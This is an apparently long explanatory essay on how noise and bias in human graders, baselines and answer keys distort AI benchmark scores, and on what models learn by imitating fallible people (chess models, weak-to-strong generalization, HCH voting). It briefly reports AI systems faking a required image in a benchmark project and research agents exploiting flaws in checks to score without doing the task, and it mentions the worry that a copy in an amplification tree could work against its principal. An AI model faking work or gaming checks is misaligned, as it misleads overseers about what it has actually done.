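*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied both the tasks and the reference work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the professional and an AI system, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The best system at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Two experts who graded the same AI work agreed 71% of the time.

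A simple model shows what that level of agreement does to the scores. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a right verdict, and each grader independently finds it with probability p. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. An AI system that always deserved to win would therefore score only 82%, and one that never deserved to win would still score 18%. If a system deserves to win a share t of the comparisons, its measured win rate is

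0.82t + 0.18(1 − t)

Noise in the verdicts therefore pulls every score towards 50%. Scores near 50%, like Claude Opus 4.1's, hardly change. The effect is large at the top of the scale. If a system improved from deserving to win 80% of comparisons to deserving to win all of them, its score would rise by only 13 points.

The real graders could declare ties. According to the appendix to the GDPval paper, OpenAI scored a verdict as 1 if the AI won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional won, and calculated the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. When one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement, so the 71% is not the share of identical verdicts. Suppose graders pick the right winner 70% of the time, declare a tie 21% of the time and pick the wrong winner 9% of the time. Their agreement would also be 71%, and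 an AI system that always deserved to win would win 70% of its comparisons, or 91% if the developer counted ties as successes.

One of OpenAI's follow-up tests fits the simple model well. OpenAI took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts to rate it. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. The simple model predicts about 24%. Two graders disagree on 29% of comparisons, and in half of those cases, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader ruled against GPT-5. GPT-5 lost or tied 61% of its comparisons, and 14.5 divided by 61 is about 0.24. Separating ties from losses would raise the prediction a little.

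The model is less accurate for weak AI systems. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, below the supposed minimum of 18%. The 12.5% excludes ties, but graders also agreed more about weak systems, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. So graders are probably least reliable on the strongest systems, where the result matters most.

Some of the disagreement reflects preference rather than error. Graders considered style and layout as well as correctness, and two reasonable clients can prefer different slides. In such cases neither piece of work is better, so a score near 50% is the right result.

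Graders may also share a bias that more grading would not remove. Patwardhan and colleagues hid the names of the AI systems, but OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised AI work and disliked it could have marked it down.

Noisy grading makes small differences hard to measure. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, tested whether their company's add-on improved AI-written plans for cancer research. On a seven-point scale, two experts rated the plans written with the add-on 0.39 points higher on average. But the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.04 to 0.90.

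### Why high agreement can mean little

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's, but that figure alone can't show that they accepted the same projects. When Mazeika and colleagues measured agreement, the AI systems failed almost every project, so the evaluators could agree often by rejecting most of the work. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.9% of projects would also agree 94.4% of the time, because 0.971² + 0.029² = 0.944. The real evaluators gave written reasons and were surely not choosing at random.

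When almost every project fails, a few mistaken acceptances also distort the score a lot. If evaluators wrongly accepted one failed project in fifty, a system that never succeeded would score 2%, close to the best score in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues therefore rechecked all the AI work that evaluators had accepted, which removes mistaken acceptances but not mistaken rejections. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

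Automated judges are much cheaper, but they can introduce their own bias. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and adjusted it until its scores matched human verdicts on four earlier systems. It scored newer systems far too high, giving 17.9% instead of 6.3% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% instead of 8.3% to Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model that was supposed to have produced the picture. The automated judge still ranked the systems in roughly the right order. The November scores are comparable with the earlier ones only if people graded them to the same standard.

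### Noisy task lengths

METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, and an estimate based on one person's successful attempt can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

Random errors in task lengths blur the relationship between length and success, which makes the fitted curve too flat. A task that really takes eight hours may be rated at two, so a model that fails it seems to fail at short tasks. Another eight-hour task may be rated at 20, so a model that completes it seems able to do very long ones. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, and METR has no tasks over 30 hours that would show where their success ends. For these models, the flat curve crosses 50% at too long a task length.

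Nobody knows the true task lengths, so METR can't remove the noise from them. In March 2026, METR estimated the noise's effect with a method called simulation and extrapolation. The analyst added more random error to the task lengths, making 200 altered datasets at each noise level, and recalculated the time horizon for each dataset. The horizon grew as noise increased, and the analyst followed that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

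The method assumes that each equal increase in the variance of the noise multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplies the horizon by r, then

corrected horizon = measured horizon ÷ r

For Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on this measure, the correction cut the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies that r was about 1.57. In 95% of the simulations, the added noise increased the horizon by between 0% and 150%, which corresponds to a correction that cuts it by between 0% and 60%. METR estimates that correcting for the noise could lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30% overall, but it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

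Other checks give smaller corrections. When the analyst lowered every rating above eight hours to eight, the horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%. When the analyst assumed that success falls off equally steeply for every AI model, the noise correction for Opus 4.6 was only 6%, but that method's uncorrected horizon was already lower. After correction, all four methods that produced an estimate gave Opus 4.6 a horizon between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

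Noise has the opposite effect on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It makes the curve too flat, so the curve drops below 80% too early and this horizon comes out too short. METR thinks the horizon should perhaps be about 20% longer, with a plausible range of 0% to 50%.

Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it makes recent progress look somewhat faster than it was. A 30% reduction in a horizon is about half a doubling, which is small compared with years of doublings. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

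### When the answer key is wrong

An AI system can also lose marks for being right. In the tax benchmark that Xiao and Cai audited, the program behind the answer key skipped a step on the form, which made 27 of the 300 reference answers wrong. If the other 273 were correct, a system that followed the form perfectly would have scored 91%. A system that skipped the same step and got 5% of the other cases wrong would have scored about 95%, ranking above the perfect system even though its true accuracy would be only about 86%.

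Automatic checks can have the same effect when they are too narrow. OpenAI's engineers found such checks in 49 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark described earlier, and the unreviewed problems may contain more. A programmer or AI system that fixed every bug in its own way could therefore score as low as 90%, while a system that remembered the original fixes could score higher.

Errors in an answer key can also distort comparisons with people. If accountants tend to forget the same step as the person who wrote the key, they get full marks for their mistake, while an AI system that includes the step loses marks. The human baseline is then too high and the AI's score is too low.

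OpenAI and the developers of Jais 3 both looked for faulty items among those that AI models had got wrong at least once. This is an efficient way to find cases where the AI was right and the answer key was wrong, but correcting just those cases can only raise AI scores. To find wrong answers that the AI shares with the key, someone also has to check a random sample of the items on which the AI was marked correct.

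### Remedies and what they cost

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in tests of AI models. They found that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They provide recommendations and a checklist for improving how researchers design, run and report baselines.

Better reporting is the easiest remedy. If developers state how many experts attempted each task and publish all their scores instead of only the best, readers can work out what kind of "human level" a system has reached. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to report how much human graders agreed and how the test for people differed from the test for the AI. But it is only a reporting standard, so following it doesn't in itself improve a poor baseline.

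Having a second professional do each task would show how an equally qualified person scores against the first. GDPval's 220 tasks took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages, so repeating them all would cost about $79,000, or more because experienced professionals earn more than the median. Repeating the Remote Labor Index would cost about $144,000 at the original prices. Repeating a random quarter of its projects would cost around $36,000 and still give a useful estimate.

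Extra graders help most if the developer takes a majority vote on each comparison. GDPval collected nine verdicts per task for each AI system and averaged them. Averaging makes the win rate more precise but leaves it biased towards 50%. Under the simple model with no ties, a majority of three graders would be right 92% of the time and a majority of five 96%, compared with 82% for a single grader. An expert's first grading of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, or about $86 of the expert's time. One extra verdict on each of the 220 tasks would cost about $19,000 per AI system at that rate, though graders who already know a task would work faster.

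The Remote Labor Index already uses majority votes, and its evaluations take only 11.4 minutes on average. Evaluating all 240 projects three times takes evaluators about 137 hours per AI system. Mazeika and colleagues suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations if agreement falls as AI work improves, and both would raise the cost.

Using four successful baseliners per task instead of one would halve the noise in task lengths, but it would cost four times as much or more, because many attempts at long tasks fail. METR's ranking of its uncertainties suggests that a tester with a fixed budget should probably spend much of it on new tasks instead, especially tasks longer than 30 hours. To check an answer key, a second expert can solve each question before seeing the reference answer. This roughly doubles the cost of writing the answers, and it won't catch a mistake that both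 experts make.

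## What does a system learn when it imitates a fallible person?

A tester can correct a wrong answer key and score the AI system again, but when developers train a system on wrong answers, it learns the mistakes, and nobody can remove them by editing a file.

Most imitation training teaches a model to predict a person's answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and training raises the probability of the one the person gave. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is small when the probability is close to one and very large when it is close to zero.

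Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and make four different mistakes, each 10% of the time. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and each mistake 2.5%, and its average penalty is 1.54. A second model matches the human frequencies exactly, and its average penalty is 1.23. Training favours the second model, although the first is right more often. The human frequencies give the lowest possible average penalty, so a perfect imitator makes each mistake as often as people do.

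The gap between the two penalties, 0.31, is the first model's KL divergence from the human answers. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, which matters for a robot that can't do everything its teacher does.

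### Drawing one answer

A model that has learned a distribution of answers still has to give one. It can draw an answer at random according to the learned probabilities, or it can always give the most likely one. A setting called temperature covers the range in between. The model raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises the correct answer in the example from 60% to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%.

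Low temperatures help only if the correct answer is the most common one. If 50% of people make the same mistake on another question, 40% are right and 10% give some other wrong answer, a model that has learned these proportions will make the shared mistake more than half the time at a low temperature.

| Temperature | Chance of a correct answer: 60% right, scattered mistakes | Chance of a correct answer: 40% right, 50% share a mistake |
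|---|---|---|
| 1 (draw in proportion) | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 29% |
| Close to 0 (always the likeliest) | 100% | 0% |

A system that always gives the most likely answer works like a vote among the people who supplied the training data. This removes errors that vary from person to person, but when most people make the same error, the system repeats it every time. It is just as consistent when the majority is right, so its consistency doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

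### Chess models that outplay their teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the favourable case with chess. The researchers trained three models on records of online games, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The records gave only the moves and the result, not the board or the ratings, and the models learned to predict how each record continued. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass its players.

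Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a temperature of 1, a model's expected quality is the average of its teachers' quality, so it can't exceed that of the best teacher. The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the answer to any question.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then give away a queen, but most other weak players would have avoided that blunder.

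Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In common positions, the moves in its training data were less varied than those in the other two sets. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player apparently doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes slips. If 1500 players mostly lack the same knowledge, a vote among them can't supply it. The researchers also say their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

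A simulation shows how much voting can improve accuracy when errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a set of facts and 100 artificial experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model that learned from the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

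People share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, but a model can still learn the truth if the people who know a subject write more about it. Suppose 70% of laypeople believe a myth about inheritance law and the rest are right, while lawyers are always right. If lawyers write a tenth of the answers in the training data, 63% of all answers repeat the myth, and a model sampled at a low temperature will repeat it too. If lawyers write half of the answers, 65% are correct. A developer can therefore correct some shared errors by changing whose answers go into the data, provided someone can identify the experts.

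### Imitating one player

Maia is a family of chess models built to predict the move a human will make, including mistakes. For the first version, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine models, each on 12 million games by players of similar strength. Each model was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on, matching just over half of their moves, while the chess program Stockfish matched 33% to 41%. Letting Maia look ahead at possible replies, which strengthens ordinary chess programs, made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

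Because Maia plays the most likely human move, it is stronger than the people it imitates. Lichess's *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia still makes many human-like blunders, presumably the ones these players have in common.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the newest version, matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test. A score near 100% isn't realistic because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, as the *Maia-2* paper (2024) points out. If someone plays a favourite move 70% of the time, the best possible prediction is right 70% of the time. This occasion noise limits how well any system can match a person, so a mismatch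 isn't always the system's error.

Maia can also learn one person's habits. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave Maia extra training on the games of 400 players, which improved its predictions of each player's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points. This required many games from each player. The improvement was about 2 points for players with 5,000 games, and for those with only 1,000 the personal model was 3 points worse than the general one. According to *Matilda* (2026), a later method that starts from the habits of similar players needs only about 20 games.

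The personal models learned each player's mistakes. Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify the player from among the 400 in 98.3% of cases by checking whose model best predicted the moves. When they used only the blunders, the figure rose to 98.9%. These players' mistakes were at least as distinctive as their good moves, which is what stable pattern noise would produce. Choosing such a model's most likely move removes the player's occasional lapses but keeps their habits. Some habits may be matters of style, but a blunder, defined here as a move that loses a tenth of one's winning chances, is hard to defend as a preference.

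A model that reproduces a weak player's mistakes may still contain the knowledge needed to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at a low rating and the best move at a high one. From the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could read 172 chess facts about each position, such as whether a particular piece was threatened, with about 96% accuracy whatever the rating.

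Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's final layer, 8.2% of its parameters, to choose the best move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the researchers chose positions that it solves when set to a high rating, so it must already have had some of the knowledge it needed. A model trained only on weak players might not have had that knowledge. But a developer who judges a system like Maia-2 by its imitation of a beginner will underestimate what it can do.

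### Learning from a weaker teacher

Language models, too, bring knowledge to their imitation training, because they first learn from vast amounts of text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a model like this would adopt its teacher's mistakes. They were interested in people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the fallible person. The small model labelled examples, and a much larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

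performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, then the student has closed half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would close none of it, because it would repeat the teacher's errors and also score 60%.

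On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model taught by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap. On the task closest to alignment work, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

The students outperformed their teachers partly because they hadn't fully learned to imitate them. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data would copy every error. In practice, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes, even before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025)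 also concludes from a mathematical analysis that students should avoid training too long on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues got better results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps when the student can already do better than the teacher, but in some settings it made little difference or worsened the results.

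Theorists have since proposed other reasons why a student might surpass its teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simple models that this can happen if the student fits its data more cautiously than the teacher did, or if the student's earlier training taught it patterns that the teacher can't capture. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds a case in which the student surpasses its teacher without either advantage, even though it trains to the end. In that case, a limit on both models has to be tight enough to block the teacher's errors but loose enough to let the correct pattern through.

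The kind of error also matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 12 teacher-student pairs and found larger gains on tasks where the teacher and student made different mistakes. They also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems will probably have a detailed picture of how people behave, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's.

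AI agents have since produced much better results on a similar problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents could have their predictions scored against the correct labels as often as they liked. Someone supervising a system on questions that no person can answer would have no such scores. When the researchers used one of the agents' best methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, performance improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

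### A robot that copies only the failures

A student that lacks one of its teacher's abilities can also end up copying mainly the teacher's mistakes. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does.

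A sensible robot would stack the blocks slowly every time, but Christiano points out that, by many natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time. The person never stacks slowly, so the robot can match the person only by failing. The two match in 5% of trials if the robot always fails, and never if it always succeeds.

He says that constant failure also minimises the KL divergence, but this depends on which distribution comes first.

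| What the robot does | D(robot‖person) | D(person‖robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | Infinite | Infinite |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | Infinite | Infinite |
| Always fails | log(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 3.0 | Infinite |

With the robot first, the formula averages over what the robot does, and the penalty is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does. The person never stacks slowly, so only the robot that always fails gets a finite score. With the person first, the formula averages over what the person does, and the penalty is infinite if the robot can't do something the person does. No version of this robot can stack the blocks in three seconds, so all versions tie with an infinite penalty.

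Christiano's result therefore requires the robot to come first. Ordinary prediction training puts the person first, but that doesn't solve the robot's problem. If the developer avoids the infinite penalty by discarding the demonstrations that the robot can't reproduce, this removes every fast success, and the robot learns to fail because only failures remain as examples.

Christiano's third measure, how hard it is to tell the robot from the person, is less clear-cut. An observer who sees one trial and has to guess who performed it would be right at most 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails otherwise. This measure at least rates the useful robot no worse than the one that always fails, though it rates it no better either.

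Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximise something. It could work out the person's goal and pursue it, or seek a high score from someone who rates how well its actions carry out the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible but would still like to fix direct imitation, because maximisation has its own risks.

### Small errors in a long task

Block-stacking takes a few seconds, but in a longer task, one wrong step can leave the system in a situation that its teacher never faced. For example, a car that has learned from a careful driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The driver hardly ever drove near the edge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back, and the car's next error is likely to be larger.

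Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, the task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + εT²

The chance that the first departure comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, that step and every later one are wrong. Adding up the expected number of wrong steps for each possible first departure gives at most ε × T(T + 1) ÷ 2, which is never more than εT².

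With one departure per thousand steps, a 100-step task would have an average of 0.1 bad steps if the system always recovered at once, and about 4.9 if it never recovered. For a 200-step task, the averages would be 0.2 and about 19. The expert's own mistakes are additional, since the bound only compares the imitator with the expert.

Recordings of a faultless driver never show how to recover from a mistake, so a system can't learn that from them. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the learner drive while the expert says what the right action would have been at each moment. The learner then trains on those answers as well as the recordings. With this method, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to the length of the task, as long as the expert could recover easily from a single mistake. But the expert has to keep supplying answers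 for situations that a competent person would have avoided.

Averaging good demonstrations can produce a bad action. If half of a model's teachers steered left around a fallen tree and half steered right, a model that must output a single steering angle and is penalized by the squared error does best by predicting the average angle, which could take it into the tree. A model that learns the whole distribution of angles avoids this because it can choose one side.

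Long written answers raise a similar difficulty, because a language model usually chooses one word or fragment at a time. Suppose 40% of mathematicians prove a theorem correctly, all starting with the same step. The other 60% share a different first step and then go wrong in six different ways, 10% each. The correct proof is by far the most common complete answer. But a system that takes the most likely step each time will start as the 60% did and end up with one of the wrong proofs. To get the benefit of a vote, the developer has to generate many complete proofs and compare them.

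### Learning from judgments and results

Many developers would reply that a capable system shouldn't depend on human demonstrations at all. It can learn from people's ratings of its work, as Christiano's approval-directed agents would, or from results that a computer checks.

OpenAI reported an early success in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020). People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and OpenAI trained one model to predict their preferences and a second to write summaries that the first would score highly. People preferred the second model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. A model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, was preferred to them 43% of the time.

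The summariser in this method still started out as an imitator, and Stiennon and colleagues penalised it for moving too far from that starting point, as measured by KL divergence with the new model as the first argument. Without this penalty, the summariser could exploit flaws in the predicted preferences, and pushing the predicted preference score too high produced summaries that people liked less.

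Training on judgments of answers can correct a mistake that many people share, but only if the judges don't share it. On the earlier question, half of people make the same mistake and 40% answer correctly. Suppose a model has learned to imitate these frequencies, and further training gives it 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus half a point for each nat of KL divergence from the original imitator. The model scores best by multiplying the correct answer's probability by e², about 7.4, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This raises the correct answer from 40% to 83%, whereas always choosing the most likely answer would have reduced it to zero. If the judges make the same mistake and reward it instead, the mistake rises from 50% to 88%.

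For mathematics and programming, developers now commonly train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a model that had already learned from human text but learned to reason through these rewards, without first imitating written solutions to the problems. During training, its success rate on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the rate to 86.7%, so most of the remaining errors were still scattered ones that voting removes.

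Imitation also affects which answers this training can reinforce, because a system can be rewarded only for answers it produces. If a model that learned from people gives the correct answer once in a million attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of producing that answer in a thousand attempts.

A check can also reward the wrong thing, as when the tests in OpenAI's coding benchmark rejected working programs. Wen and colleagues saw their agents exploit flaws in checks. On a task meant to test whether a model could verify mathematical solutions, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was often correct, so it could score well without verifying anything. On a similar task with computer programs, an agent grouped the programs by which AI model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

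Many tasks that experts disagree about have no such check. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a prison sentence is fair, and it may take years to learn whether releasing 20 kingfishers on an atoll was wise. For these tasks, developers still have to rely on what people do or what they say is good.

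## Can many copies of one person correct that person's mistakes?

A developer who has to rely on one person's judgment can ask for it more than once. In HCH, an imagined tree in which copies of one person pass sub-questions to further copies, some of the many copies could check the work of others. This helps only if the copies make different mistakes.

### How mistakes build up

Suppose an answer takes ten steps and a different copy does each one. Every copy fails 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the answer. The chance of a spoiled answer is then

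1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%. With 100 steps it is 63%. To keep the risk below 10% in the billion-person tree described earlier, each copy could fail only about once in ten billion attempts.

Iterated amplification trains each AI model to imitate a person helped by the previous model, so errors can compound from one round to the next. If the person relies on ten answers from a model that fails 1% of the time, the next model learns to fail 9.6% of the time, and the one after that 63%.

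Mistakes do less damage in many real tasks. A house buyer loses nothing if one copy gets the crime rate wrong for a neighbourhood that was too expensive anyway, and the copy that combines the findings may notice a figure that doesn't make sense. But Christiano was mainly worried about a worse failure, in which a copy works against the person it is supposed to serve. A single copy like this could ruin the whole answer if it were in the right place.

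### Voting among three copies

Engineers can deal with an unreliable computer by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. If each run fails with probability ε, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%.

Reliability amplification, which Christiano proposed in 2016, adapts this to decisions. Three copies of an AI system discuss what to do, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. Two bad copies could outvote a good one, but the chance of getting two is only of order ε².

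One bad copy among three is much more common, with a probability of about 3ε. If the two good copies can't tell which proposal is bad, the system will pick the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate is back to about ε. If they can do better than chance, the rate falls below ε, and repeating the procedure could lower it further.

In the ideal case, voting on each step works better than voting once at the end. Three copies that vote on each of the ten steps above would spoil the answer only 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% if each worked through all ten steps before a single vote. With a vote on every step, the failure rate in iterated amplification would fall from 1% to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. But this works only if the rate starts below about 3.5%. A rate of 5% would rise to 7% after one round, because ten steps add more failures than the votes remove.

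### What the vote requires

A calculation has one right answer, so the runs that don't fail will agree, but a decision may have many good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing at random among the 100. Three copies will almost always propose three different answers. If the copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

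Mistakes are even harder to correct in a series of decisions. Suppose three architects each have a plan for a house, and they vote for the one who wants to start with a courtyard. If the other two don't know what the courtyard is for, they can't correct that architect's later mistakes. The copies therefore have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them to accept its proposal. And they need enough time, because arguing about proposals leaves less time to work on the problem. Christiano expected the procedure to make a system less capable. He hoped that larger trees would more than make up for this, which he thought plausible but far from certain.

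The problem is less severe for a system that learns from a person's scores. If the person scores an action wrongly 1% of the time, the action's average score changes by only about 0.01, so the system should still avoid very bad actions.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

A reader of Christiano's proposal noticed that it assumes a small chance of failure on every question. Voting makes failure more likely on a question that the copies usually get wrong. Christiano left such questions to a separate step he called security amplification.

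Most people get some questions wrong every time. Suppose someone always errs on 3% of questions and errs 2% of the time on the rest. One copy of that person fails on 4.9% of questions (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02). A majority vote of three copies removes nearly all the occasional errors but leaves all the errors they make every time.

| Who answers | Failure rate on one question | Chance of at least one failure in ten questions |
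|---|---|---|
| One copy | 4.9% | 40% |
| A majority of three copies | 3.1% | 27% |
| A majority of three, if all errors were independent | 0.7% | 7% |

Even a million copies would fail on 3% of questions. Voting removes occasion noise but leaves the person's stable pattern noise and any bias the person shares with everyone else.

In HCH, where every copy starts from the same few days, voting may not even remove occasion noise. Identical copies that receive the same question in the same words will give the same answer, with the same mistakes. Voting can help only if something varies, such as the wording, the order of the evidence or the day on which the developer recorded the person. A trained imitator can provide some variation if it samples its answers at random.

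Voting does the most harm on questions that a person usually but not always gets wrong. If the person is wrong 60% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 65% of the time with three copies and about 98% of the time with 101. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports the same effect in AI models. On most of the hard science problems tested, a vote among 64 answers from the same small language model was less accurate than a single answer.

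### What one person's extra guesses are worth

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by one AI model count as 2.6 independent attempts. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ. For the doctors who estimated tumour volumes in the earlier example, lasting differences between doctors made up 100 of the 125 units of noise variance, so ρ is 0.8. However many times one doctor repeats an estimate, the average counts as no more than 1.25 estimates from different doctors.

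Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain's competition, held in the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

Averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy, but the average of five or ten guesses by one person was less accurate than the average of one guess each by two people. After removing the effect of learning between guesses, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging an unlimited number of guesses by one person is only as accurate as averaging one guess each by about 1.5 people. Personal bias, a person's lasting tendency to guess too high or too low, varied about twice as much as the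 random part of the guesses. This implies that a second guess from the same person reduces squared error about a third as much as a guess from someone else. Vul and Pashler's figure was about a tenth.

Averaging two guesses from the same person cut the squared error by 16% to 18% when the person entered both at the same moment, and by about 30% when they waited more than five weeks between guesses. People chose for themselves when to guess again, so the delay may not explain the whole difference, and an earlier attempt to replicate Vul and Pashler's finding found no benefit from waiting. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that, even with unlimited delays, averaging one person's guesses would be no more accurate than averaging two people's. HCH can't use delays between guesses if its copies come from one short period.

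Adding more people didn't remove the bias they shared. The players' typical guess (the geometric mean of all entries) was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers had a similar idea long before HCH. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The expected benefit depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

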